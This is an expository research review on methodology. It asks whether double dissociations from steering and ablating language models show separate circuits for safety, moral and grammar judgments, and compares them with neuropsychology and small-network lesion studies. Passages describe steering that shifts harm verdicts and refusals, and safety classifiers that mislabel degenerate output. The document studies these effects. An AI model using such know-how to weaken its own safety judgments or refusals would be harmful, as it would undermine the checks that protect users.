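An intervention that breaks a model's grammar ratings but leaves its safety ratings intact produces a single dissociation. This result is less informative if grammar is the harder task, because a resource artefact would produce the same pattern. Grammar does seem harder to judge than morality, at least on the sentences that Cho and colleagues used. The idea that safety judgments have a wider decision margin is a version of the resource artefact.

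To complete the double dissociation, a researcher would need a second intervention under which safety ratings are worse, and grammar ratings better, than under the first. Ideally, the grammar ratings would match the unmodified model's, which would make the second dissociation classical. A drop in refusals wouldn't count as worse safety ratings.

This second result would be more informative than the first, much as KF was more informative than HM. If grammar judgments are always more fragile than safety judgments, damage to a shared resource should never disrupt safety judgments alone. But even both results together wouldn't rule out redundancy, because safety judgments could depend on components that grammar judgments don't use and have more of those components than they need.

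### Do the moral and grammar vectors complete the pair?

Cho and colleagues found something close to this second result for moral ratings. In their case, one patient is Qwen2.5 7B with its moral vector reversed, and the other is the same model with its grammar vector reversed. Reversing the moral vector made moral ratings worse and grammar ratings better, while reversing the grammar vector made grammar ratings worse.

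Grammar ratings were therefore better in the first patient than in the second, which is half of the crossed pattern. The other half requires moral ratings to be better in the second patient. Reversing the moral vector reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings to .68, so this half holds if the correlation stayed clearly above that level when the grammar vector was reversed. This is likely, since the researchers report that the other vectors affected moral judgments less than the moral vector affected other judgments. So the results probably form a double dissociation between moral and grammar ratings. The unequal strength of the two interventions doesn't undermine this conclusion, because different amounts of damage to one resource can't produce a crossed pattern.

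In Shallice's terms, reversing the moral vector produced a classical dissociation, if "normal" means the unmodified model's performance. Reversing the grammar vector produced another classical dissociation if moral ratings stayed at their usual level, and a strong or trend dissociation if they fell slightly. Crawford and Garthwaite's second criterion would require a test of whether a vector's effect on moral ratings differed from its effect on grammar ratings, which Cho and colleagues did not run. The missing test hardly matters for the moral vector, because one score fell and the other rose, but it does matter for the grammar vector.

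The improvement in grammar ratings is a bigger complication, because the argument against a single resource assumes that losing some of it never helps. Here the model rated grammar better after an intervention that damaged its moral ratings. A single moral signal could explain this if it supported moral ratings and interfered with grammar ratings. It could also explain the grammar vector's effect, but only if reversing that vector strengthened the signal. Grammar ratings would then get worse, while moral ratings, already close to human ones, would have little room to improve. This explanation seems far-fetched, but the crossed pattern alone doesn't rule it out.

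If reversing the grammar vector also slightly damaged moral ratings, that would strengthen the case for separate signals. Moral and grammar ratings would then move in opposite directions when researchers reverse the moral vector and in the same direction when they reverse the grammar vector. This pattern is Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association, which rules out a single signal of this kind.

Researchers can make both interventions in identical copies of a model, whereas comparing two patients means assuming that their brains worked alike before they were damaged. Cho and colleagues also found the same overall pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. But double ablation is a poor substitute for a lesion, and single ablation, which is closer to one, had no reliable effect on moral ratings.

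The results also don't meet Teuber's requirement of different lesion sites, because both vectors act on the residual stream, to which many components contribute. Shallice pointed out that two people with blind spots in different parts of their visual field also form a double dissociation, although the cells responsible for the two areas belong to the same visual system. Moral and grammar information could likewise occupy different directions in the stream even if the same components produced both. The experiments therefore support partly separate representations of morality and grammar but provide little evidence of separate circuitry.

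Moral and price ratings don't form a double dissociation, because reversing the economic vector didn't produce the opposite selective failure. For safety ratings, there is no documented case of either half of a double dissociation.

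## Why can a double dissociation appear without separate systems?

Two tasks can use all the same parts of a system and still form a double dissociation if each relies more on different parts. Chance can also produce the pattern if researchers look at many cases of damage and pick out the most striking pair. Damage to one part can disturb others, so a patient may lose an ability that the damaged part did not provide.

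Much of the evidence comes from artificial neural networks that researchers trained and then damaged on purpose. The researchers know how these networks are built, so they can check whether a network that shows a double dissociation has separate systems.

### Two pathways for every word

Patient PW, whose brain damage had affected his reading, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Patient CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. He could not read "milk" or "tree" but could read "applause" and "evidence". An obvious explanation is that the brain has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

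In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut examined a network he had built with Shallice, which produced both patterns without two such systems. It learned to read 40 words, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact" that differ by one letter. The letters activated a layer of 10 intermediate units, which activated units for 98 features of meaning, such as "man-made" or "has duration". A second network turned the meaning into a pronunciation.

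The letters reached the meaning units by this direct pathway, but the network also had a clean-up pathway, a loop from the meaning units to 10 further units and back. If the direct pathway produced a slightly wrong set of features, the loop moved it towards a meaning the network had learned. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words only 4.7, so a concrete word sent a strong signal into the loop and relied heavily on it to correct errors, while an abstract word depended more on the direct pathway.

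Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random from one place at a time, 50 times for each place and amount of damage. Two of the average results show the double dissociation:

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

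This is the crossed pattern that Shallice required, which a single resource can't explain. The network does have two pathways, but neither is a system for one kind of word. Damaging the loop made the network misread more than half of the abstract words, which wouldn't happen if the loop served only concrete words. Removing a fifth of the connections at the start of the direct pathway made the network misread nearly half of the concrete words. Less severe damage to the loop affected both kinds about equally.

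The double dissociation therefore correctly indicates that the network has distinct parts, but it is misleading about what they do. A language model could produce a double dissociation between moral and grammar ratings in the same way. Some of its components might mainly track which events a sentence describes, and others how its words fit together. Both ratings would depend on both kinds of component, since word order determines who abandoned whom, but moral ratings would suffer more from losing the first kind and grammar ratings from losing the second.

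Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) tested a simpler network than Plaut's in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*. Its letter units connect directly to its meaning units, which also connect to one another. They trained 10 versions on 80 words, copied each 10 times and damaged the 100 copies at random. Removing connections between letters and meanings usually did more harm to abstract words, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete ones. Damaging the connections among the meaning units almost always did more harm to concrete words.

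Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results from the first site as double dissociations within a single part of the network. That is generous, because they put each patient on one side or the other however small the difference was, a practice that Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria should prevent. They also measured error as the distance between the features that the network produced and the correct ones, which depends on how many features a word has. A network that produced no features at all would be √18 ≈ 4.2 away from a word with 18 features but only √5 ≈ 2.2 away from one with five. This difference may account for some of the trouble with concrete words.

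### Do larger networks behave this way?

Bullinaria and Chater argued in 1995 that many double dissociations in artificial networks appear only because the networks are small. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria extends their experiments and explains that a single unit in a small network can contribute so much that it acts as a module by itself.

Suppose an output unit adds up contributions of 5, −3 and 1, for a total of 3, and the answer depends on whether the total is positive. Removing the first contribution leaves −2 and reverses the answer. If 100 contributions of 0.03 make up the same total, removing one leaves 2.97. Bullinaria therefore calculates a ratio for each contribution:

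C = one contribution / the sum of all contributions

When he trained a network with 30 hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, many contributions were larger than the total. With 100 hidden units on the same task, very few were. He estimates that avoiding these artefacts takes tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly needs.

In the larger networks, the double dissociations turned into single ones. The networks learned items that followed a rule, and items that appeared often in training, first and lost them last. This happened whether the researchers removed units, removed connections, shrank all the connection strengths or added noise to them, because training had pushed the totals for these items furthest from the threshold for a correct answer. This is a small-scale example of the decision-margin explanation, and it implies that a single dissociation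 is not unusual in a large, fully shared network.

Bullinaria doesn't regard Plaut's network as a counterexample. In his view, opposite deficits are to be expected because the two pathways contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and the only dispute is whether to call the pathways modules, a word he suggests avoiding. But the dispute is about more than terminology for a researcher who wants to know whether a model has machinery for safety, because finding that a part matters more for safety is different from finding that it is dedicated to safety.

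He also found an exception to the 1995 conclusion. He trained a network on 200 regular items, which followed a rule, and 20 irregular ones, which didn't. He showed it the irregular items about 30 times as often, so that their frequency roughly offset the advantage of being regular. Light damage then mostly affected the regular items, and heavy damage mostly affected the irregular ones. Removing units and removing connections had these effects at different rates, so comparing the two kinds of damage could give a fully crossed double dissociation even though no part of the network specialised in either kind of item.

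This took careful balancing, but Bullinaria notes that some of the balance occurs naturally in language, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. Safety and grammar judgments may also differ in several ways at once. Developers train assistants heavily on harmful requests, whereas grammar follows firmer rules and comes up in every sentence a model reads.

The artefacts seen in these small networks could also occur in a language model, despite its far greater size, because they depend on how much of the total signal comes from the part that the researcher removes. If one attention head supplies most of the signal for a judgment, switching it off could have an effect as erratic as removing one unit from a network of 30. Researchers can measure each head's share before they draw conclusions from its removal.

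### Finding a crossed pair by looking long enough

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, raised the problem that a double dissociation can appear by chance. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form the plurals of English nouns and the past tenses of verbs, both regular and irregular. They then made 1,065 damaged copies of one trained network, each missing a random 3% of its connections.

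Lesions that did the same amount of damage had different effects. Scores on each type of word, as a percentage of the intact network's score, formed a rough bell curve and occasionally exceeded 100%. Some lesions largely spared irregular nouns but badly impaired regular verbs, and others did the opposite. One lesion of each kind is enough for a double dissociation, even though the same units and connections handled all the words.

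The study probably exaggerates the role of luck. There were only 26 irregular nouns, and the intact network got 20 right, so a single word changed the score by five percentage points. The researchers also damaged the network at the stage of training when they expected it to be most sensitive. Longer tests and a better-trained network would narrow the spread of results, but some lesions would still fall at the extremes.

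Those are the lesions that attract attention. Most people with head injuries have an unremarkable mixture of problems, as Juola and Plunkett point out, and journals publish the remarkable cases. Suppose that luck alone gives a lesion a 1% chance of producing a striking dissociation in one direction and a 1% chance in the other. Two lesions picked at random will form a striking double dissociation with this probability:

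2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002

Among 1,000 lesions, a researcher should expect about 10 striking cases in each direction, and so has 10 × 10 = 100 crossed pairs to choose from. Davies's Bayesian calculation, which gave a double dissociation a probability of 0.001 if one system performs both tasks, applies to two patients chosen without regard to their results. Applying it to the best pair from 1,000 lesions would badly overstate the evidence.

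Steering experiments make this kind of search easy. A researcher who tries two vectors at 27 layers, with 10 positive and 10 negative strengths, has 2 × 27 × 20 = 1,080 settings, about as many as Juola and Plunkett had lesions. If each setting has a 1% chance of breaking grammar ratings while sparing moral ones, and a 1% chance of doing the reverse, about 11 settings will show each pattern by luck. That luck comes mainly from which sentences were used to test the model and build the vectors.

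Neighbouring layers and similar strengths also tend to give similar results, so settings that show the pattern by chance will occur in runs. Five adjacent layers with the same pattern may therefore provide little more evidence than one. A researcher can guard against this by choosing the layer and strength on one set of sentences and testing that choice on sentences about different deeds. Cho and colleagues, for instance, found their improvement in price ratings at the best layer, so it may overstate the intervention's effect on new sentences.

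### Damage that spreads

Researchers who infer what a damaged part of the brain did from what a patient can no longer do have to assume that the other parts work as they did before the damage. Farah (1994) called this the locality assumption and argued against it in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*.

Her argument drew partly on a network she had built with the psychologist James McClelland. Some of its units represented what things look like and others what they do, and the two groups supported each other. The network represented living things mostly with the visual units. When the researchers damaged those units, the network also lost knowledge of what living things do, because too little activity remained to support it. Someone who saw only the network's answers might conclude that the damage had hit a store of knowledge about living things, but the network had no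 such store.

In *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption* (1994), Plaut responded that networks of this kind were a problem for strong modularity instead. Another reply, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), accepts that damage can have wider effects but argues that this does not imply distributed processing, in which many units jointly represent each thing. It adds that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on locality.

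If locality means that switching off one component leaves the outputs of the others unchanged, it is almost certainly false in a transformer. Every later component reads the residual stream, so switching off an attention head changes the input to all of them. A model might stop rating a bombing as harmful because it lost a head that computes something about harm, or because a later component malfunctions when its input differs from the inputs it was trained on.

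Researchers can investigate this far more easily in a model than in a brain. They can record the output of every later component before and after the damage. They can also switch off the head while holding those later outputs at their original values. If the harm rating then stays intact, the damage originally disrupted it through those later components.

### Choosing the cases and the tasks

In *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001), Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone argued that before researchers measure a dissociation, they decide which patients count by using the same theory that those patients are supposed to support. A neuropsychologist who believes in a separate reading module looks for a "pure" case, a patient with damage to that module and nothing else. To decide whether a case is pure, the neuropsychologist needs a list of other problems that the patient mustn't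 have, and that list depends on which modules the neuropsychologist believes in.

When a patient doesn't fit the theory, researchers can keep the theory by calling the case impure and adding to the list of exclusion criteria, or by splitting a module in two. Van Orden and colleagues, whose main example was reading disorders, argued that neither the criteria nor the number of modules ever stabilizes.

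The choice of tasks can be circular too. Suppose a researcher steers a model and finds that it can no longer rate sentences for grammar but can still correct their errors. If she believes in a separate grammar circuit, she may decide that correction draws on other abilities and drop it from the study. If correction had failed and rating had survived, she could have dropped rating instead. Either way, grammar would appear to fail selectively. Choosing the tasks and exclusion criteria before steering would remove much of this freedom, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a test of grammar.

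### The Donkey Kong transistor

These problems would be mild if researchers could damage a system one part at a time, test every part and repeat each test exactly. Jonas and Kording (2017) could do all three in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which treated a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, as if it were a brain. Its three "behaviours" were starting the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked which games still started.

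Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed and one that only Space Invaders needed together give a perfect double dissociation, which can't be explained by chance or by uncertainty about what counts as normal performance. But the chip has no circuitry dedicated to Donkey Kong. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that the games happen to use differently.

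The dissociation is real, since one game needs that transistor and the others don't. The pair even satisfies a minimal definition of separate circuitry, on which each task needs components that the other doesn't. But naming the transistor after the game would be a mistake, because a fourth game might have needed it too if the test had included one.

A model's safety judgments could depend on an attention head unrelated to safety. If most of the harmful texts in a test were requests and most of the grammar items were statements, a head that detects requests could be necessary for the harm ratings but not the grammar judgments. Repeating the experiment would give the same result, so testing the head on harmless requests and harmful statements would reveal more about its function.

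### Evidence without proof

Neuropsychologists have mostly answered these objections by no longer claiming that a double dissociation proves there are separate systems. The memory researcher Alan Baddeley summed up this position in the title of a 2003 paper, "Double dissociations: not magic, but still useful". Davies, building on Coltheart's work, observes that reaction times can't prove a theory either, yet nobody publishes papers called "Reaction times don't mean much". He thinks the artificial networks matter because they provide new alternatives to the old explanations.

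Patient CAV shows how such a competition can work. He read abstract words better than concrete ones. Chance could explain this fairly well, since he was the only known exception among patients with his type of reading disorder when Plaut and Shallice described their network. But CAV also did better with abstract words when he matched spoken words to pictures, which suggests damage to his grasp of meaning and not just to his reading, and his reading problem was severe at first. Chance accounts for neither fact. The network accounts for both, because it does better with abstract words only after severe damage to the loop attached to its meaning units. Separate systems for the two kinds of word could also explain both facts, but wouldn't have led anyone to expect that the damage had to be severe.

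Networks can't account for every double dissociation, either. Patient KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular ones. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Bullinaria reports that his single-route reading networks, when damaged, behaved like KT but never like WB. WB's pattern is therefore still a reason to look for something more than a single shared route.

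### When the researcher chooses the damage

A researcher who steers a language model doesn't have to wait for suitable patients, and repeating an intervention on the same sentences gives the same activations, apart from negligible rounding differences. This considerably weakens some of the objections. Juola and Plunkett drew a similar conclusion about their own network: modellers can damage it repeatedly, so they can report averages instead of unusual individual cases.

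Exact repetition alone doesn't rule out chance, because it reproduces accidents in the choice of sentences as well as real effects. It helps to vary the sentences, for example by rebuilding the moral vector from different deeds. Luck is an unlikely explanation for Cho and colleagues' moral and grammar results, because they agreed across three models. But all three models rated the same sentences, so an oddity in those sentences could have affected them all.

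The objections from Plaut's network and from the microprocessor still apply fully, because more precise damage would not have changed either result. The percentages for Plaut's network are averages over many lesions, and Jonas and Kording had complete control over their experiment.

Plaut's explanation doesn't quite fit the moral and grammar results. Each pathway in his network helps with both kinds of word, so damage to either pathway lowers both scores. But reversing the moral vector improved grammar ratings. A shared part that helped one judgment and hindered the other could produce that result without being specific to morality.

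## Could the steering method itself produce the difference?

Yes, steering could disrupt a model's grammar judgments but not its safety judgments even if both use the same components, if the safety judgments start further from the point at which they would change. A researcher can also create the difference by accident, by using a worse vector for one judgment, steering one more strongly than the other, or scoring the answers in a way that hides the damage.

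These problems are most serious for a single dissociation, such as the one between safety and grammar. They are less serious for the crossed pattern that Cho and colleagues probably found in moral and grammar ratings, because different amounts of damage to one resource can't produce that pattern.

### One circuit, two margins

Suppose a single circuit produces both verdicts. For each item it computes a decision margin m, which is positive when the model leans towards the correct verdict, and steering subtracts a fixed amount, the push. The chance of a correct verdict is then:

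P(correct) = σ(m − push), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns a score into a probability. A score of 0 gives .5, and large positive scores give probabilities close to 1. The numbers in this table are illustrative, with a margin of 1 for grammar and 4 for safety:

| Push | Grammar verdict correct (m = 1) | Safety verdict correct (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .73 | .98 |
| 2 | .27 | .88 |
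| 5 | .02 | .27 |

With a push of 2, the model gets most grammar verdicts wrong, but its safety verdicts fall by only 10 percentage points. On a test of 34 items, that is three or four extra mistakes, which a researcher could easily attribute to chance. With a push of 5, safety verdicts are exactly as bad as grammar verdicts were with a push of 2. A researcher who stopped at 2 would report selective failure, although the model has only one circuit and no backup components.

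### Does steering act like a fixed push?

The best evidence that it does comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, and steered it towards personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They also put up to 128 example answers that fitted the persona in the prompt. Their formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which undoes σ and recovers the underlying score:

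log-odds of the persona's answer = a × steering strength + b + evidence from the examples

Once fitted, the rule predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths not used in the fit, with a correlation of .98. Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same kind of rule mathematically for a simplified model, in which the scores of possible next words change in proportion to steering strength.

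Bigelow and colleagues found that steering changed the model's answers a great deal when the prompt contained few examples. When it contained many, the model gave the persona's answer almost every time, whichever way they steered it within the range where their formula holds. The model, the persona and the vector were the same in both cases, but the additional examples had increased the margin, moving the answers far from the point at which they would change.

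The formula also suggests a reason besides scoring why Yu and colleagues could shift moral answers steadily while Cho and colleagues found moral ratings hard to disturb. The logistic curve is steepest at a probability of .5, where its slope is .25. At a margin of 4, the slope is only about .018, so a small push moves an evenly balanced answer about 14 times as much as one with a margin of 4. Questions about the importance of loyalty are probably near the steep part of the curve, and judgments about abandoning one's children near the flat part.

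Disturbances other than steering follow a similar pattern. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) adds irrelevant text to questions for models that take both images and text. The new margin is roughly a × (old margin) + b, and the answers with the smallest original margins change most often. A disturbance can therefore shrink a margin as well as shift it. If it halves every margin and then subtracts 1, a margin of 1 becomes −0.5 and the verdict reverses, but a margin of 4 becomes 1 and the verdict stays the same.

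None of this measures the margins of grammar or safety judgments. Bigelow and colleagues' formula also describes averages over many questions, so it may fit individual verdicts less closely.

### A vector that misses its target

A steering vector estimates the direction the model uses for a judgment, and the estimate may be better for one judgment than for another. Cosine similarity measures the match, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Suppose a researcher attacks the safety judgment in the table with a vector of length 5. If its cosine similarity with the true direction is .9, the push along that direction is 4.5 and accuracy falls to .38. If the similarity is only .5, the push is 2.5 and accuracy is still .82. The same judgment would therefore look fragile or robust depending on how good the estimate was.

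Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether researchers can spot such vectors in advance. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Each one paired answers that showed some behaviour with answers that didn't, and the researchers measured how well the model's activations separated the two groups:

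separation = (distance between the two averages)² / (total variance within the two groups)

Steerability was how much the model's preference between the two answers changed per unit of steering strength. Across six models, separation and steerability correlated at .76, and controlling for the dataset or the layer reduced this only to .74.

To find out why, they generated artificial activations with a known true direction. The better separated the groups were, the more closely the estimated vector matched that direction (rank correlation .91). This suggests that poorly separated groups are hard to steer because they yield poor vectors, though the evidence from real models is only correlational. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same relationship in 36 datasets.

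Overlap between the groups also makes the vector depend more on the method used to build it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the difference of means with the direction a simple classifier uses to separate the two groups. For compassion, the two directions had a cosine similarity of .98 or .99. For honesty in a Qwen model, where the groups overlapped more, it was .80.

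Cho and colleagues tested their moral vector more stringently than their grammar vector. Projections onto the moral vector correlated with human ratings of 464 separate moral scenarios. For grammar, they showed that correct and incorrect sentences had different average projections (p < .001), but two groups can differ reliably on average and still overlap heavily. If the grammar vector was the poorer estimate, that could partly explain why reversing it had so little effect on moral ratings.

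### Dose, layer and token position

Cho and colleagues' double ablation changes an activation by twice its projection onto the vector, so it may have changed activations more for one vector than for the other. If sentences had a typical projection of 6 onto the moral vector and 2 onto the grammar vector, double ablation would move the activations by 12 and 4, respectively. Even changes of equal size might have different effects, because later layers can be more sensitive to one direction than to the other.

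Steering strength also affects abilities that the researcher isn't trying to change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning. For methods with an adjustable strength, stronger intended effects generally came with more unintended damage to qualities such as fluency, knowledge and truthfulness. A steering experiment at a single strength may therefore show only which ability fails first as strength increases.

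The choice of layer can matter just as much. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards behaviours such as flattery and hallucination at each of 22 layers. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B gave the target answer 36% of the time without steering. Steering raised this to 48% at the layer that best separated the training examples, and to 80% at the most effective layer. Someone who had tried only the layer with the best separation might have concluded that the behaviour was resistant to steering. Hallucination was their worst case, though, and testing the three layers with the best separation usually captured nearly all of the possible improvement (a median of 97%).

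Some steering directions also favour the words of the answer more strongly than others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to an intermediate vector to show which words that vector favours. Steering worked best for the concepts and layers where the vector already favoured the target word. A harm vector may strongly favour the word "unsafe", while a grammar vector has no obvious link to the number −7, so the form of the answer could make the harm verdict easier to change.

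Cho and colleagues tried each vector at one layer at a time, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain their results. Token position is a bigger worry. They calculated each vector from the last token of a sentence but intervened at every token, including the instructions. Activations at the last token may reflect what happened to the children at the rest stop, while the evidence of a wrong verb may be strongest at the verb itself. If so, a vector calculated from the last token would work better for morality than for grammar.

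### Activations the model never normally produces

A strong enough push damages the model generally instead of shifting the judgment. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, very strong steering drove the probability of the persona's answer towards .5, the level of guessing, even with many examples in the prompt. The simple formula predicts that grammar verdicts would be right only 2% of the time with a push of 5, but a real model might be guessing at that strength. The strength at which answers broke down also varied between personas, so general damage can look selective at some strengths.

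*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a control for this. The experiment steers yes-or-no answers along a meaningful direction, then repeats the procedure with a new random direction, perpendicular to the first, for each question. If unusual activations were enough to change the answers, both directions should change them about equally often.

Cho and colleagues relied on unrelated tasks instead. Reversing their vectors didn't affect ratings of animal size, which makes a general breakdown unlikely. But that task requires one number between 0 and 100 for one animal, whereas the moral and grammar tasks require rating ten sentences at once. A slightly damaged model might still be able to do the animal task but fail at the other two.

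### Scores that miss the damage

Measures with an upper limit compress changes near the top. In the illustrative table, a push of 2 lowers both log-odds by 2, but it reduces grammar accuracy by 46 points and safety accuracy by 10. Correlations are also compressed near 1. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral vector in Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation for moral ratings fell by .24, from .92 to .68, while the best result for price ratings was a rise of .35, from .20 to .55. Fisher's transformation, a standard correction that stretches the scale near 1, turns these changes into .76 and .42. The moral ratings therefore moved further than the raw figures suggest, although they still broadly agreed with human ones.

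Reversing the economic vector didn't affect the price ratings, possibly because they were already so poor that they had little room to get worse. Projections onto that vector did correlate with real prices, at .77 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss large changes in a model's output. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) altered the activations of eight models. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.7 points, but the same interventions substantially rewrote up to 88% of the models' written answers to harmless requests. The rewritten answers weren't necessarily worse. A multiple-choice answer depends only on which of four letters scores highest, so it can stay the same under an intervention that changes most of the words in a paragraph.

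A printed verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is coarser still, and wouldn't change if steering cut the probability of "unsafe" from .98 to .60.

Dang and Ngo also discovered that two widely used safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, disagreed about text that had degenerated into repetition. They gave both classifiers the same 240 outputs from a steered Gemma 2 9B, half of them fluent and half degenerate. The classifiers agreed on the fluent text but not on the rest:

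| Classifier | Degenerate outputs labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.3% |

One classifier rated the model's broken output as perfectly safe, while the other rated it as highly unsafe. When Dang and Ngo compared two interventions on this model using Llama Guard, the rates of harmful output differed by 46 points. Counting degenerate text as not harmful eliminated the difference.

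These classifiers were judging another model's output and were not steered themselves. But a steered model that judges safety could also have a default answer for input it can no longer interpret. If that default is "unsafe", the model will get every harmful request right and appear robust. Testing it on harmless requests would reveal the problem, because it would call those unsafe too. A broken grammar judge that calls every sentence well formed would fail on the ungrammatical sentences, which are the ones a researcher is most likely to check.

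### How a steering vector travels through the model

At each token, an attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier token and copies information from those tokens into the residual stream. Steering could disrupt either step.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusals in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and tested separately the effects of which tokens the attention heads attend to and what information they copy. In one test, they steered the models but forced every head to attend to the same tokens as in an unsteered run. In others, they held the copied information at its unsteered values or removed the steering vector from the input to particular components.

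| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 9% |
| Changes in the information heads copy | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on that information | 47% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP layers | 45% |

The losses add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. For instance, the direct effect on the copied information is part of the total change in that information. Steering apparently works mainly by changing what the attention heads write and hardly at all by changing where they attend.

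Steering resembles a fixed push partly because of how an attention head computes its output. If the head attends to the same tokens as before, the steering vector's direct contribution to that output points in the same direction whatever the sentence is about. Only the size of the contribution varies, because the model rescales activations before they enter each head.

If this holds for other kinds of steering, the method could affect some computations more than others. To check whether a verb agrees with its subject, a model has to find the subject, which depends partly on where its attention heads attend. Steering would mostly leave that step intact. By itself, this would make grammar judgments *more* robust to steering, so it doesn't explain the puzzle.

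Cheng and colleagues also built refusal vectors using three methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between .10 and .42, but they acted through circuits that overlapped by about 90% or more. So very different vectors can act through nearly the same components. But all three vectors were meant to change refusal, and the researchers didn't test judgments of harm or grammar.

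### More like stimulation than a lesion

During some brain operations, surgeons pass a weak current through a small area of the brain while the patient names pictures. The patient may be unable to find a word, then recover when the current stops. The current adds activity to working tissue, whereas a lesion destroys tissue along with whatever it contributed.

Adding a steering vector is closer to the current. Every component keeps working, and the information the model has extracted from the sentence remains alongside the added signal. That is why example answers in the prompt could offset steering in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments. They interpret steering as changing what the model expects before it considers the evidence, without changing the evidence itself.

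Steering may therefore override a grammar judgment without removing anything the judgment depends on, and a safety judgment may survive only because the evidence for it was stronger. Switching off a head is much closer to a lesion. Directional ablation is partly like one, because it removes a signal but leaves the components that produce it. Double ablation replaces the signal with its opposite, so it doesn't closely resemble either.

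Steering can also improve performance, which is harder to explain if it only removes something. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on abilities it didn't target, and that reversing the direction removed those gains or turned them into losses. The improvement in grammar ratings that Cho and colleagues reported may be a similar effect. If so, strengthening the moral signal instead of reversing it should make those ratings worse.

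### Controls

Each of these artefacts has a practical control:

| Possible cause of the difference | Control |
|---|---|
| Different margins | Compare grammar and safety items with equal margins in the unmodified model |
| A poorer vector for one judgment | Measure separation on new sentences, and rebuild each vector by another method |
| Unequal dose | Test a range of strengths for both judgments and compare the whole curves |
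| Layer or token position | Test several of each, and choose between them on separate sentences |
| Unusual activations | Repeat with meaningless vectors of the same length, and score fluency separately |
| Ceiling or floor | Include borderline items, and compare changes in log-odds |
| Coarse verdicts | Record the probability of every possible answer |
| A default answer | Include harmful and harmless texts, and report errors on each |

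Yang and colleagues made their meaningless vector by shuffling the labels on the training examples before taking the difference of means. This is probably a stricter test than using a random direction, because the shuffled vector still reflects ways the model's activations normally vary, while a random direction may have little effect on later layers.

Matching the margins will be the hardest control, because models judge most of the harmful texts in standard tests with great confidence. A researcher would need safety cases that the model is unsure about, such as a question about storing fireworks at home, and grammar errors that it is equally unsure about. In the illustrative model, a push of 2 lowers a safety item with a margin of 1 from .73 to .27, just as it does for grammar. If real safety verdicts with that margin stayed near .73 under a push that reversed grammar verdicts, and the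 vectors were equally good, a wider margin could not explain the difference.

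## Do ablation studies find one evaluation circuit or several?

Ablation studies suggest that a language model uses many of the same components to rate a sentence's grammar, compare the meanings of two sentences and score a chatbot's reply. Each task also has components of its own. None of these studies traced a circuit for rating harm, so it is unknown whether judgments of harm use the shared components.

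The most relevant evidence comes from Feldhus and colleagues, who traced several kinds of judgment through a model and then removed the components they found. Other researchers have damaged models to look for separate mechanisms for different language abilities. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they compared the damage with.

### From a rating to a circuit

Feldhus and colleagues studied five open-weight models: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The models rated, from 1 to 5, how grammatical a sentence was, how consistent a hypothesis was with a premise, how similar two sentences were in meaning, how positive a Yelp review was, and how good a chatbot's reply was. The grammar items came from CoLA, a standard collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

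The researchers paired items with opposite correct ratings, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one with the same number of tokens. The rest of the prompt was identical, so any difference between the two ratings had to come from the items themselves.

They then estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to that difference. A connection runs from a sender, which writes to the residual stream, to a receiver, which reads from it later:

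effect of a connection ≈ (sender's output on one prompt − its output on the other) · gradient at the receiver

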